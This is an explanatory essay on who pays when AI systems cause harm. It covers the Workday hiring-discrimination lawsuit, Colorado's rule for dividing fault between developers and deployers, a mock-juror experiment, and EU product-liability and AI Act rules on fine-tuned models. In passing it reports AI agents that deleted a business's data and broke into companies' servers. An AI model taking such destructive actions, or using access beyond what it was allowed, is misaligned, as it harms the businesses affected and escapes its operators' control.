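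Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October, would clarify AI developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Congress has not enacted it. The freight company could benefit as a third party, since it has no contract with the developer and never chose to deal with its agent. The freight company would still have to rely on ordinary tort law for the part of the loss that the retailer could have prevented more cheaply.

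## Hiring software and Colorado's rule of relative fault

Job applicants, like the freight company, rarely have a say over the AI that affects them. From 2017, Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, which sells personnel systems to businesses. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and experience in finance, IT support and customer service. According to his complaint, every employer turned him down. He applied to one company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there on contract.

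In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, in a federal court in California, alleging that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Workday's tools are specialised products, but its position is much like that of a general-purpose model's developer, because it made the system and another business used it to choose people.

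### Why Mobley could sue the vendor

Workday argued that federal discrimination law didn't cover it because the law applies to employers and it was only a software vendor. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on those words when she let the disparate-impact claims proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that an employer that hands a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to another company makes that company its agent, and that the agent can itself be liable, whether it does the work with people or with software. Like the judge in *Garcia*, she was assuming at this stage that the allegations were true.

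The employers don't escape liability by delegating, so Mobley could have sued them as well. But one rejection by one employer proves very little. The pattern appears only across many employers, all of which used Workday. Lin compared Mobley's record to that of 100 similar, qualified applicants who had all failed with a single employer. No employer could have seen this pattern in its own files, but Workday could at least have looked for it.

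Lin also considered who could correct the problem. An earlier appeal court had refused to hold individual supervisors liable for discrimination, partly because an employer that has to pay will quickly correct its supervisors. Lin thought this reasoning didn't protect Workday, because its customers allegedly lacked such tight control over its algorithms. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who have no idea it does so. The lawyer conceded that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that if the vendor were exempt, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, although the vendor could have prevented the harm by not building the filter.

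The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She also said that vendors that take no part in choosing applicants are not the employer's agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, this rule excludes both the spreadsheet's maker and the company whose email program delivers the rejections.

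A general-purpose model could fall on either side of this line. If an employer tells a chatbot to reject every applicant over forty, the developer resembles the maker of a spreadsheet. If the employer asks for the ten best applicants and interviews those ten, the model is doing what Workday's tools allegedly did. But it is far from clear that the employer has delegated anything to the developer, which may not know that the employer is hiring.

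Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the developer of an open-weight model is not an agent, because it has no arrangement to act on the employer's behalf. The employer alone would then be liable, even for a bias that was in the weights when the developer published them. That result is reasonable if the employer can find the bias by testing its own copy, but poor if the developer could have found it once for everybody.

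Tools that only recommend applicants to a recruiter are harder to classify. Chang's test is how much weight the recommendation carries in practice. If recruiters almost never override it, the vendor is an agent. Chang suggests that applicants could point to the vendor's advertisements, such as a promise to cut recruiters' screening time by some percentage. Under this test, the vendor's liability would depend partly on how careful its customers' recruiters are, which it can't control. But it does control how it presents a score, and it can expect recruiters to skip reading applications if it sells the product as a way to do that.

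### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over forty bring their age claims together. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

The applicants have had trouble getting evidence. Workday had tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make it hand over the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. They advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing too. This complicates Sharkey's argument that lawsuits reveal hidden risks. The threat of liability may well have encouraged Workday to test, but the public and the employers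 using the tools haven't learned the results.

The same judge refused to make Workday produce the applicants' records. CDF Labor Law (2026) points to a clause in Workday's standard contract under which each customer owns its content, so Workday did not legally control the records. Yet some of the customers had told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday. An applicant who wants to compare the scores of older and younger people therefore needs records from the employers, who may send him back to the vendor. The judge did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools and the reports might show what it knew about the tools' effects.

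In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed. Workday had argued that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were. Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reported that the ruling covers applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools in the state.

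On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of older applicants and to reject much larger classes that might include millions of people. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It said that two companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, customers control some of the cheapest precautions. A hearing on the older applicants' group is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

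Mobley's theory matters more now that an April 2025 executive order has directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang points out that the order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue. Since October 2025, California's regulations have defined an employer's agent to include someone who carries out the employer's traditional functions through an automated system. Colorado has gone further and written a rule for dividing fault.

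### Who is a developer in Colorado?

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaces the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It concerns "consequential decisions", which are those about people's access to jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The law covers a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the result, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. A deployer is any business in Colorado that uses a covered system.

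A business counts as a developer if it makes or sells a covered system, as Workday does; makes a component that it designs, markets or otherwise intends for use in such a system; or deliberately changes a system's use so that it becomes covered. A single hiring product can therefore have more than one developer. If a vendor builds an applicant-ranking tool on a general-purpose model, and the model's maker advertises the model for that purpose, both companies are developers and the employer is the deployer.

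The definition leaves out several businesses that might otherwise qualify:

- A company that sold a system is not a developer if an unaffiliated firm then modified it in a way that changed its intended use.
- The maker of a component is not a developer if another firm built the component into a covered system without its actual knowledge.
- A business that develops a system for its own internal use, and doesn't offer it to others for consequential decisions, is not a developer.

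The law has a separate exemption for general chat tools that answer people's questions in ordinary language. It applies only if the tool's terms of use forbid relying on its output for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends the tool for such decisions. An employer that sets up a chatbot to choose between applicants probably can't use this exemption, even if the chatbot's terms forbid that use.

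The exemption for components only partly follows Traynor's logic. A glassmaker that doesn't know what a customer will put in its bottles has a good excuse. But the exemption depends on what the component's maker actually knew, not what it should have known, so a developer that avoids finding out how customers use its model is safer from liability than one that asks. The federal AI Agent Accountability Act would avoid this problem, because a developer that should have known about the danger could be liable too.

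### Relative fault

Section 6-1-1707 governs lawsuits for discrimination under Colorado law when a covered system influenced the decision. The court must divide fault for the violation between developers and deployers. The Colorado rule keeps both in the case, whereas the AI LEAD Act would let many deployers leave if the developer could pay.

A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A developer that forbids use for hiring decisions in its terms but promotes it in its advertisements can therefore still be liable. The deployer stays liable for its own acts, and neither firm can offer the use of AI as an excuse.

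The section does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows. If existing law allows none, an applicant whose employer goes bankrupt can collect only the developer's share of the damages. The European Union has chosen joint and several liability for defective products.

Colorado also voids any promise to indemnify a developer or deployer for damages from its own part in the discrimination, although both may still buy insurance. Chang would instead hold vendors liable and let them redistribute the cost with their customers through indemnities. Like Traynor's approach in *Vandermark*, this assumes that the firms can really bargain. A large vendor that imposes its standard terms on a small employer can leave its tool faulty and make the employer, which can't repair it, pay the damages. Colorado's ban prevents this, but it also blocks sensible bargains.

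One exception to the ban gives developers a reason to be open with their customers. A deployer may indemnify a developer for uses that the developer never intended, but only if the developer has met its duty to inform deployers. Under that duty, which appears in section 6-1-1702, the developer must tell deployers:

- the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
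- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it;
- how to use and monitor it, and how a person should review its output.

The developer must also give notice of important updates within a reasonable time. This duty would help the airline that tests its chatbot on Monday and doesn't know the model changed overnight.

However, the duty has a large gap because it covers only known limitations. The law does not require developers to test for bias, and a developer that has never tested has few known limitations to report. The law also lets developers withhold information that other laws protect from disclosure, and a vendor might argue that this includes test results prepared for its lawyers, like Workday's. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation. An applicant might still use the developer's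 silence as evidence of its fault.

Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, a deployer must explain what part the system played and how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer if the deployer has been told them. Ramakrishnan worried that victims often can't tell which model injured them. A rejected applicant in Colorado should have a better chance of finding out, but has to ask.

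The law does not define fault, and disparate impact claims like Mobley's require neither intent nor carelessness. A court dividing fault in such a case will therefore need another basis for comparing the two firms. The obvious one is what each could have foreseen and prevented, and at what cost. Although Section 6-1-1707 does not mention Calabresi's comparison, it may bring judges closer to it than most tort rules do.

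It is also unclear how many new defendants the section creates. The section provides that a developer "may be held liable" for discrimination under state law, which seems to answer Workday's argument that vendors aren't covered. But the law creates no new right to sue, so a developer could reply that applicants must first show that the existing discrimination statutes apply to it.

### An employer that fine-tunes a model

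Suppose a warehouse company in Denver rents a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it on ten years of its own hiring records. Its managers used to favour younger people, and the model learns to do the same. The company then uses it to choose whom to interview from 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 600 under forty and 400 forty or older.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 180 of 600 (30%) | 96 of 400 (24%) |
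| After fine-tuning | 180 of 600 (30%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

At the younger group's rate, 120 older applicants would have got interviews. The fine-tuned model chose only 60, so another 60 missed out on interviews. The original model would have passed over 24 of them, and the company's records account for the other 36.

The company is clearly a deployer. Changing the model into a covered system would normally make it a developer too, but the exclusion for internal use applies because it doesn't offer the system to anyone else. The exclusion makes little difference to its liability, since deployers are also liable for their share. But if the company began selling its tool to other warehouses, it would become a developer and would have to tell them about the risks it knew of.

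The position of the model's developer depends mostly on how it sold the model:

| How the developer sold the model | Is it a developer under the law? | Does it owe a share? |
|---|---|---|
| It forbade hiring decisions and never promoted them | Probably not | No |
| It promoted the model for any business task and didn't mention hiring | Unclear | Unclear |
| It advertised the model for ranking applicants | Yes | Yes, according to its fault |

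Suppose the applicants' losses total $1 million. In the last case, a court might start from the 24 and 36 lost interviews and assign 40% of the fault to the developer ($400,000) and 60% to the company ($600,000). It could then adjust the shares for conduct, for example if the company had ignored the developer's warning to test for age bias. If the developer had forbidden using the software for hiring decisions, it would owe nothing under section 6-1-1707, and the company would presumably owe the whole $1 million.

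The warehouse company is the cheapest cost avoider for the 36 interviews. It chose the records, and it could have asked whether its managers' old decisions were worth copying. It could also have found the problem in an afternoon by running 200 applications through the model twice, changing only the dates that reveal an applicant's age. The developer had no way of knowing whom the company had hired in the past. Colorado's rule places this part of the loss on the right firm, however the developer sold the model.

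The other 24 are more difficult. The company's test would have revealed them too, since it measures total bias, whatever its source. But every employer that ranks applicants with this model starts with the same bias against older people, and the developer could have measured it once and trained the model to reduce it. As with the clinics and the missing allergies, the developer and the deployer could each take a worthwhile precaution. Colorado's rule gives the developer a reason to take its precaution only if the developer sells the model for hiring.

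This limit makes some sense because a developer can't test its model for every decision a customer might make with it, and a clear prohibition prevents harm at little expense if customers obey it. The limit is much harder to justify if the developer can see from its logs that thousands of customers are ranking applicants anyway. Learning of a forbidden use neither triggers the duty to inform deployers nor removes the developer's protection from liability under the section. The developer could warn those customers or block the requests at little expense, but the section gives it no reason to do either. Other state law might, because the legislature expressly left any separate liability in place.

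### How mock jurors divide the blame

Relative fault requires someone to turn a judgment about two firms into percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this in an experiment reported in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented accidents, which produced 398 records. The four were a kidnapping faked by a scammer with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leak of an author's confidential manuscript, and an AI agent's deletion of a business's data.

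Participants first learned simplified legal tests for fault. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last round, participants learned the rules for turning fault into damages and saw a live calculation of what each party would owe.

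Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI itself in at least one. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, cases written so that the deploying company helped cause the harm.

Three participants' answers show how this blame could change in the second round. Each had initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

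| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third moved blame to the victim and the user, and even reduced the deployer's share.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this movement in two ways. The first assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's blame, and by that measure some of it went to the victim or user instead in 71 of 97 records (73%). The second allows the victim's or user's share to rise proportionally and counts only larger increases, which occurred in 26 of 95 records (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, because a participant who raises every remaining share proportionally hasn't really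 changed her mind about anyone. Even that figure may be too high, because some people may simply have had second thoughts, and the study had no comparison group that divided the blame twice without hearing that the AI couldn't be at fault.

In Colorado, shifting blame to the victim should do less damage, because section 6-1-1707 gives courts no new power to make the applicant bear part of the loss. Shifting blame to the user could still cost the victim money if the user can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They found little sign that jurors would abuse such a rule by inventing fault. After participants learned about rules with sharp thresholds, only 10 of 258 records crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One of those 10 records, though, raised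 the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe the whole loss, and the participant explained the change with an assumption that was not in the case.

The experiment offers some support for relative fault as a way of finding the cheapest cost avoider. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party, including whether it had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. When they compared two parties that had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of these features received at least as much blame in 84% of pairs, against about 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. The percentages themselves were much less consistent. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. A jury may therefore be fairly good at deciding which firm was more at fault but poor at choosing between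 60% and 75%, which determines what each firm pays under Colorado's rule.

The participants never had to divide blame between a developer and a separate deployer, because Nguyen and colleagues treated the two as one party. They reasoned that companies can settle the division by contract. In Colorado, the ban on indemnities largely rules that out for discrimination, so a court will have to divide the blame.

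## The European Union's rules: several parties liable at once

In Europe, an injured person will soon be able to collect the whole loss from one liable company and leave it to recover the other companies' shares. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It imposes strict liability for defective products that businesses first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

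A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from late summer, reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, and the firm expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others, including France, had taken only the first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

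### Who is liable for a defective product

The directive defines software as a product, a point on which American judges still disagree. A digital service also counts as a component if a product needs the service to perform one of its functions, so a developer probably can't avoid liability by renting out its model instead of selling a copy.

Three kinds of business matter most for AI:

- The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, even if the defect is in a component.
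- The manufacturer of a defective component is liable too, if the component made the product defective.
- A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer.

Under the EU's rules, a company that puts its own name on someone else's product is also a manufacturer. A deployer that adds only a logo and a chat window will therefore be liable like the bottler, although in *Escola*'s terms it looked like a retailer.

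If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product is liable, as Amazon was said to be for the exploding laptop battery. This could matter for American and Chinese developers, because another EU law, the AI Act, requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. If that representative also counts under the directive, victims will have someone in the EU to sue.

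A business that only uses another company's product is not on the list. A hospital that deploys an unmodified app may be liable for negligence under national law, but not under the directive. If one of its doctors carelessly relies on the app's bad advice, the app's manufacturer still owes the patient compensation for the whole loss, because another party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The patient's own carelessness can reduce it.

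A component maker has a defence much like the American one for component suppliers. It is not liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A manufacturer can also usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, a defence Traynor would have allowed.

That second defence fails if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. If a hosted model changes after a customer rents it, the developer therefore can't rely on the model having been safe at the start. Control is harder to judge for open weights. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't install it for anyone, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a licence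 that permits fine-tuning as consent to whatever a customer does.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares such a model for free is exempt. A company that gives away a model to promote its paid services is probably still covered, because the directive applies to free products supplied in the course of business. If an app company builds the hobbyist's model into something it sells, it is the manufacturer and the victim can sue it.

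Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. The family of the wellbeing app's user could therefore sue. These rules would not have let Jake Moffatt recover his air fare, Derek Mobley claim for the jobs he didn't get, or Hugging Face recover the cost of cleaning up its servers.

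### Evidence, and claims between the companies

The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But once she has made a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Gladys Escola could have relied on the malfunction rule, since bottles don't normally explode when someone picks them up. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her injury. The company can rebut any of these presumptions,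 so its evidence of careful testing still matters, but the victim now has a way to obtain the test results.

Workday withheld its bias tests from Mobley because its lawyers had directed the testing. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers, so that tactic may work less well there. The directive also requires countries to publish their highest courts' judgments in these cases, and the European Commission to collect them in a public database. This would support Sharkey's argument that lawsuits produce information about risks.

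A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific knowledge. The test is what was scientifically known, rather than what a reasonable garage would have known, which settles a question left open by the example of the garage chain's bad emails. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't defend itself by saying it never read the research on weakened safeguards. Countries may drop this defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

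If several companies are liable for the same harm, their liability is joint and several, and no contract can limit what they owe the victim. The company that pays can then claim from the others under national law, with one exception. A manufacturer that builds software into its product cannot claim from the software's maker if the maker was a small enterprise when it released the software and the manufacturer agreed to waive that right. The waiver protects a start-up from a potentially ruinous claim by a large customer, but the victim can still sue the start-up directly.

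### When a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act, in force since 2024, requires companies to test, document and monitor their AI, and regulators can fine them if they don't, but it doesn't compensate victims. Its heaviest duties fall on "providers", which include the developers of general-purpose models and the businesses that build AI systems. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* explains how a deployer can become a provider, sometimes without knowing it.

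Article 25 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. A business becomes the provider of such a system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these is easy to do by accident. Hacker and Holweg write that if a personnel department runs a few job applications through ChatGPT for a first screening, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks the results by hand.

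Whether a customer has changed a system's purpose can depend on how the original provider described it. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidance from May treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. A customer who puts such a system to a high-risk use has presumably not changed its purpose.

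The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, amended Article 25. The original provider must now give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. These duties are close to the inexpensive warning a customer needs before fine-tuning a model. But the original provider has none of them if it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. As in Colorado, a developer that puts a prohibition in the right place can be excused from helping customers who ignore it.

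Article 25 does not cover changes to a general-purpose model that isn't part of a high-risk system, but guidelines from the European Commission (2025) do. Under the guidelines, a business that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

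Hardly any fine-tuning comes close. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If a company fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, they cancel out and only the data matters. Suppose a developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a company fine-tunes it once on 20,000 conversations of 750 tokens each, or 15 million tokens:

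15 million ÷ 15 trillion = one millionth.

The company would need about 333,000 times as much data to reach a third of the computing power the developer used. If it can't find out or estimate that amount, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Even above the threshold, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used, unless the model carries systemic risk. The Commission says few modifications may qualify now but expects the number to grow. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to its *General FAQ*. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that further guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain were still in preparation in June 2026.

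Hacker and Holweg make a good cheapest-cost-avoider argument for leaving most duties with the original developer. Discussing models that only write code, they argue that one company can act at the source instead of a thousand companies downstream. But even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so they would keep the Commission's threshold and add a quick study of the likely consequences. A company that found a major new risk would become a provider, however little computing power it had used.

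### Two tests that can disagree

The Product Liability Directive has its own test for a substantial modification, and it doesn't mention computing power. If product-safety law sets a threshold, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

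Applied to fine-tuning, this second test can give the opposite answer from the Commission's threshold:

| Modification | New provider of the model under the Commission's threshold? | New manufacturer under the directive's own test? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning for medical use that makes dangerous answers more common | No | Yes, if the developer had not foreseen the change |
| Very extensive retraining that only makes answers safer | Yes | Probably not |

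Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. They argue that the AI Act is the relevant product-safety law, so its definition should decide both questions. They achieve this match partly by adding their study of consequences to the AI Act's test. Under the Commission's threshold alone, a company could cause a serious new danger without becoming a provider or, on their reading of the directive, a new manufacturer. But they accept that a company might be a manufacturer under the directive without being a provider. The Commission's FAQ supports treating the tests separately, since it limits the guidelines to the AI Act.

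The condition about foresight could give developers a reason to write less thorough risk assessments. Suppose a developer writes in its assessment that customers will fine-tune its model for medicine and that this will weaken its safeguards. If a customer then does so, the modification may not be substantial, because the developer foresaw it, and the customer may not become a new manufacturer. A developer that left the prediction out might shift some liability to its customers, but not all of it, because courts also consider reasonably foreseeable uses when they decide whether the original model was defective.

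The disagreement won't matter for many companies, because a company that builds a model into its own app and sells the app is the manufacturer of a finished product, whatever it did to the model. The modification test matters more to a hospital that fine-tunes an existing product for its own patients, or a firm that alters a model and passes it on.

### A patient with kidney disease

Suppose a company in Vilnius downloads an American developer's open-weight model and fine-tunes it on those 20,000 doctor-patient conversations. In February 2027 it starts selling an app that gives medical advice. A woman with kidney disease asks which painkiller to take, the app recommends one that is dangerous for her, and her kidneys fail. Her losses come to €200,000.

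Under the AI Act, the company is the provider of the app, because it built and sells it. It is not the provider of a new model, because it used only a millionth of the original computing power. If the app is a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment, it is probably also high-risk. But the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products until August 2028. If the company broke those duties after that date, the patient could ask the court to presume that the app was defective. She can't do that in 2027, because the duties don't yet apply.

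Under the directive, she can sue the company as the app's manufacturer. The court will consider the needs of the patients the app is meant for, some of whom have bad kidneys. Once her claim is plausible, she can obtain the company's training data and test results. She can also sue the developer if its model was a defective component.

Hacker and Holweg propose finding the source of the harm by putting the same questions to the original and the modified model. Here are some invented results, showing dangerous answers to 1,000 questions from kidney patients:

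| Original model | Fine-tuned model | Apparent source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | The fine-tuning |
| 60 | 60 | The original model |
| 30 | 60 | Both |

In the first case, only the company would be liable, while in the third, the company and the developer would each be liable for the whole loss. If the court divided the third loss equally, each would end up paying €100,000. But if the company went bankrupt, the developer would have to pay the full €200,000.

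In the second case, Hacker and Holweg would put the liability on the developer. That matches the directive where a business has only modified a product, because the business isn't liable for a defect in a part its modification didn't affect. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so it is hard to say which parts it didn't affect. A company that sells a finished app does not have this defence. Like Ford in *Vandermark*, it is liable to the victim for a defective component and must recover the money from the supplier.

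The comparison can also be unfair to the company in the first case. Perhaps the original model's good answers depended on safeguards that almost any medical fine-tuning would have damaged. Experts could check by fine-tuning a rival's model on the same conversations. If the rival's dangerous answers rose only from 2 to 5, the developer's model was unusually fragile. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, but fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of an open model. Hacker and Holweg would also make an exception for a developer that failed to warn of a known limitation.

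If the company had instead fine-tuned a hosted model through an API, the developer would have trouble arguing that the defect arose outside its control, because the developer itself would have carried out the modification, on weights it controlled. The Commission likewise suggests that control over the weights may help decide who has modified a model.

### Does joint liability make companies careless?

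The patient can sue without knowing whether the training data or the original model caused her injury. Traynor would have approved, because he wanted to spare injured people a chain of lawsuits and thought that a carmaker and its dealer could divide the liability between themselves. The directive also improves on *Escola* by giving the victim access to the company's records.

The directive does less well by Traynor's standard of prevention, because it does not impose strict liability on businesses that only deploy a product. For the missing drug allergies, the clinics' checks prevented more harm than the developer's training, but the directive would not make the clinics strictly liable. A developer that paid the patient might recover something from a careless clinic, but it would have to show that national law allows this.

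One objection to holding several companies liable at once, already seen in the clinic example, is that a company that pays only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it. Suppose that having doctors review the app's answers would cost the Vilnius company €250,000 a year and prevent €400,000 of harm. If courts always split losses equally, the review saves the company only €200,000, so the company will skip it even though it is worthwhile.

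But courts don't have to split losses equally. If the court dividing the loss makes the Vilnius company bear all of the €400,000 that the review would have prevented, the company will pay for the review. The court then has to do the cost-benefit calculation that Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted courts to avoid. But the dispute is now between two companies with records and experts, and the patient can be paid before it ends. The directive leaves claims between the companies to national law, however, so a company's incentives may depend on which country's courts divide the loss.

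The objection is more serious when one company has little money. If the Vilnius company is worth only €50,000, a €200,000 judgment threatens it no more than a €50,000 one, and the developer pays the rest. But proportionate liability wouldn't make the company any more careful, since it still couldn't pay more than it has, and the patient wouldn't be fully compensated. Joint liability at least gives the developer of a hosted model a reason to find out which customers are selling medical advice and whether they can pay for their mistakes. The developer of an open model can't choose its customers, so it would mainly respond by releasing fewer models or testing them more thoroughly first.

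### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, intended to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Hacker and Holweg regret the withdrawal because a victim who sues outside the Product Liability Directive must usually prove that a particular company was careless, which can be impossible when several companies contributed to the system.

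The loss matters most for claims against deployers and for harms such as defamation. National courts can still address these. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. The wife of a former German president separately sued Google after its search engine paired her name with "prostitute". Hacker and Holweg think the same duty to act on complaints should apply to companies that make, modify or deploy language models. This duty would help people who notice the harm and complain, but it would not address the first injury.

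Discrimination is somewhat different, because EU law already makes liability for it strict. But the law doesn't specify which company in an AI supply chain is liable. Hacker and Holweg would hold the original developer liable alongside the others only if its unmodified model produced much the same discrimination. That test would be awkward to apply to the warehouse company in Denver, because the original model already favoured younger applicants and the company's fine-tuning made this worse.

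The summer's break-ins by AI agents have revived the argument over liability in Europe. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when AI companies' experiments harm people or businesses. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help much in such cases. It doesn't compensate companies, and it may not cover a research model that its developer never releases, because such a model may not count as being on the market.

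Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act may be complete on safety duties, but it doesn't say who should compensate a company whose servers an agent has broken into. In some countries, such as Germany, the company could perhaps sue by arguing that the developer broke a provision of the Act that was meant to protect it.

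## Contracts and insurance: who ends up paying

Courts and legislatures decide whom a victim can collect from, but a developer and a deployer can move the loss between themselves by contract, and either may be able to pass it to an insurer. If contracting and insurance were both cheap and easy, it would matter much less which company was liable to the victim.

### Two firms that can bargain

The best-known argument for this view comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, explains it with a railway whose steam trains set fire to a farmer's crops. Suppose the cheapest way to prevent the fires is for the farmer to grow clover, which burns less easily. If the farmer bears the cost of the fires, he will plant clover, and if the railway bears it, the railway will pay him to do so. He plants clover either way, as long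 as contracts cost nothing and everyone makes the best available deal.

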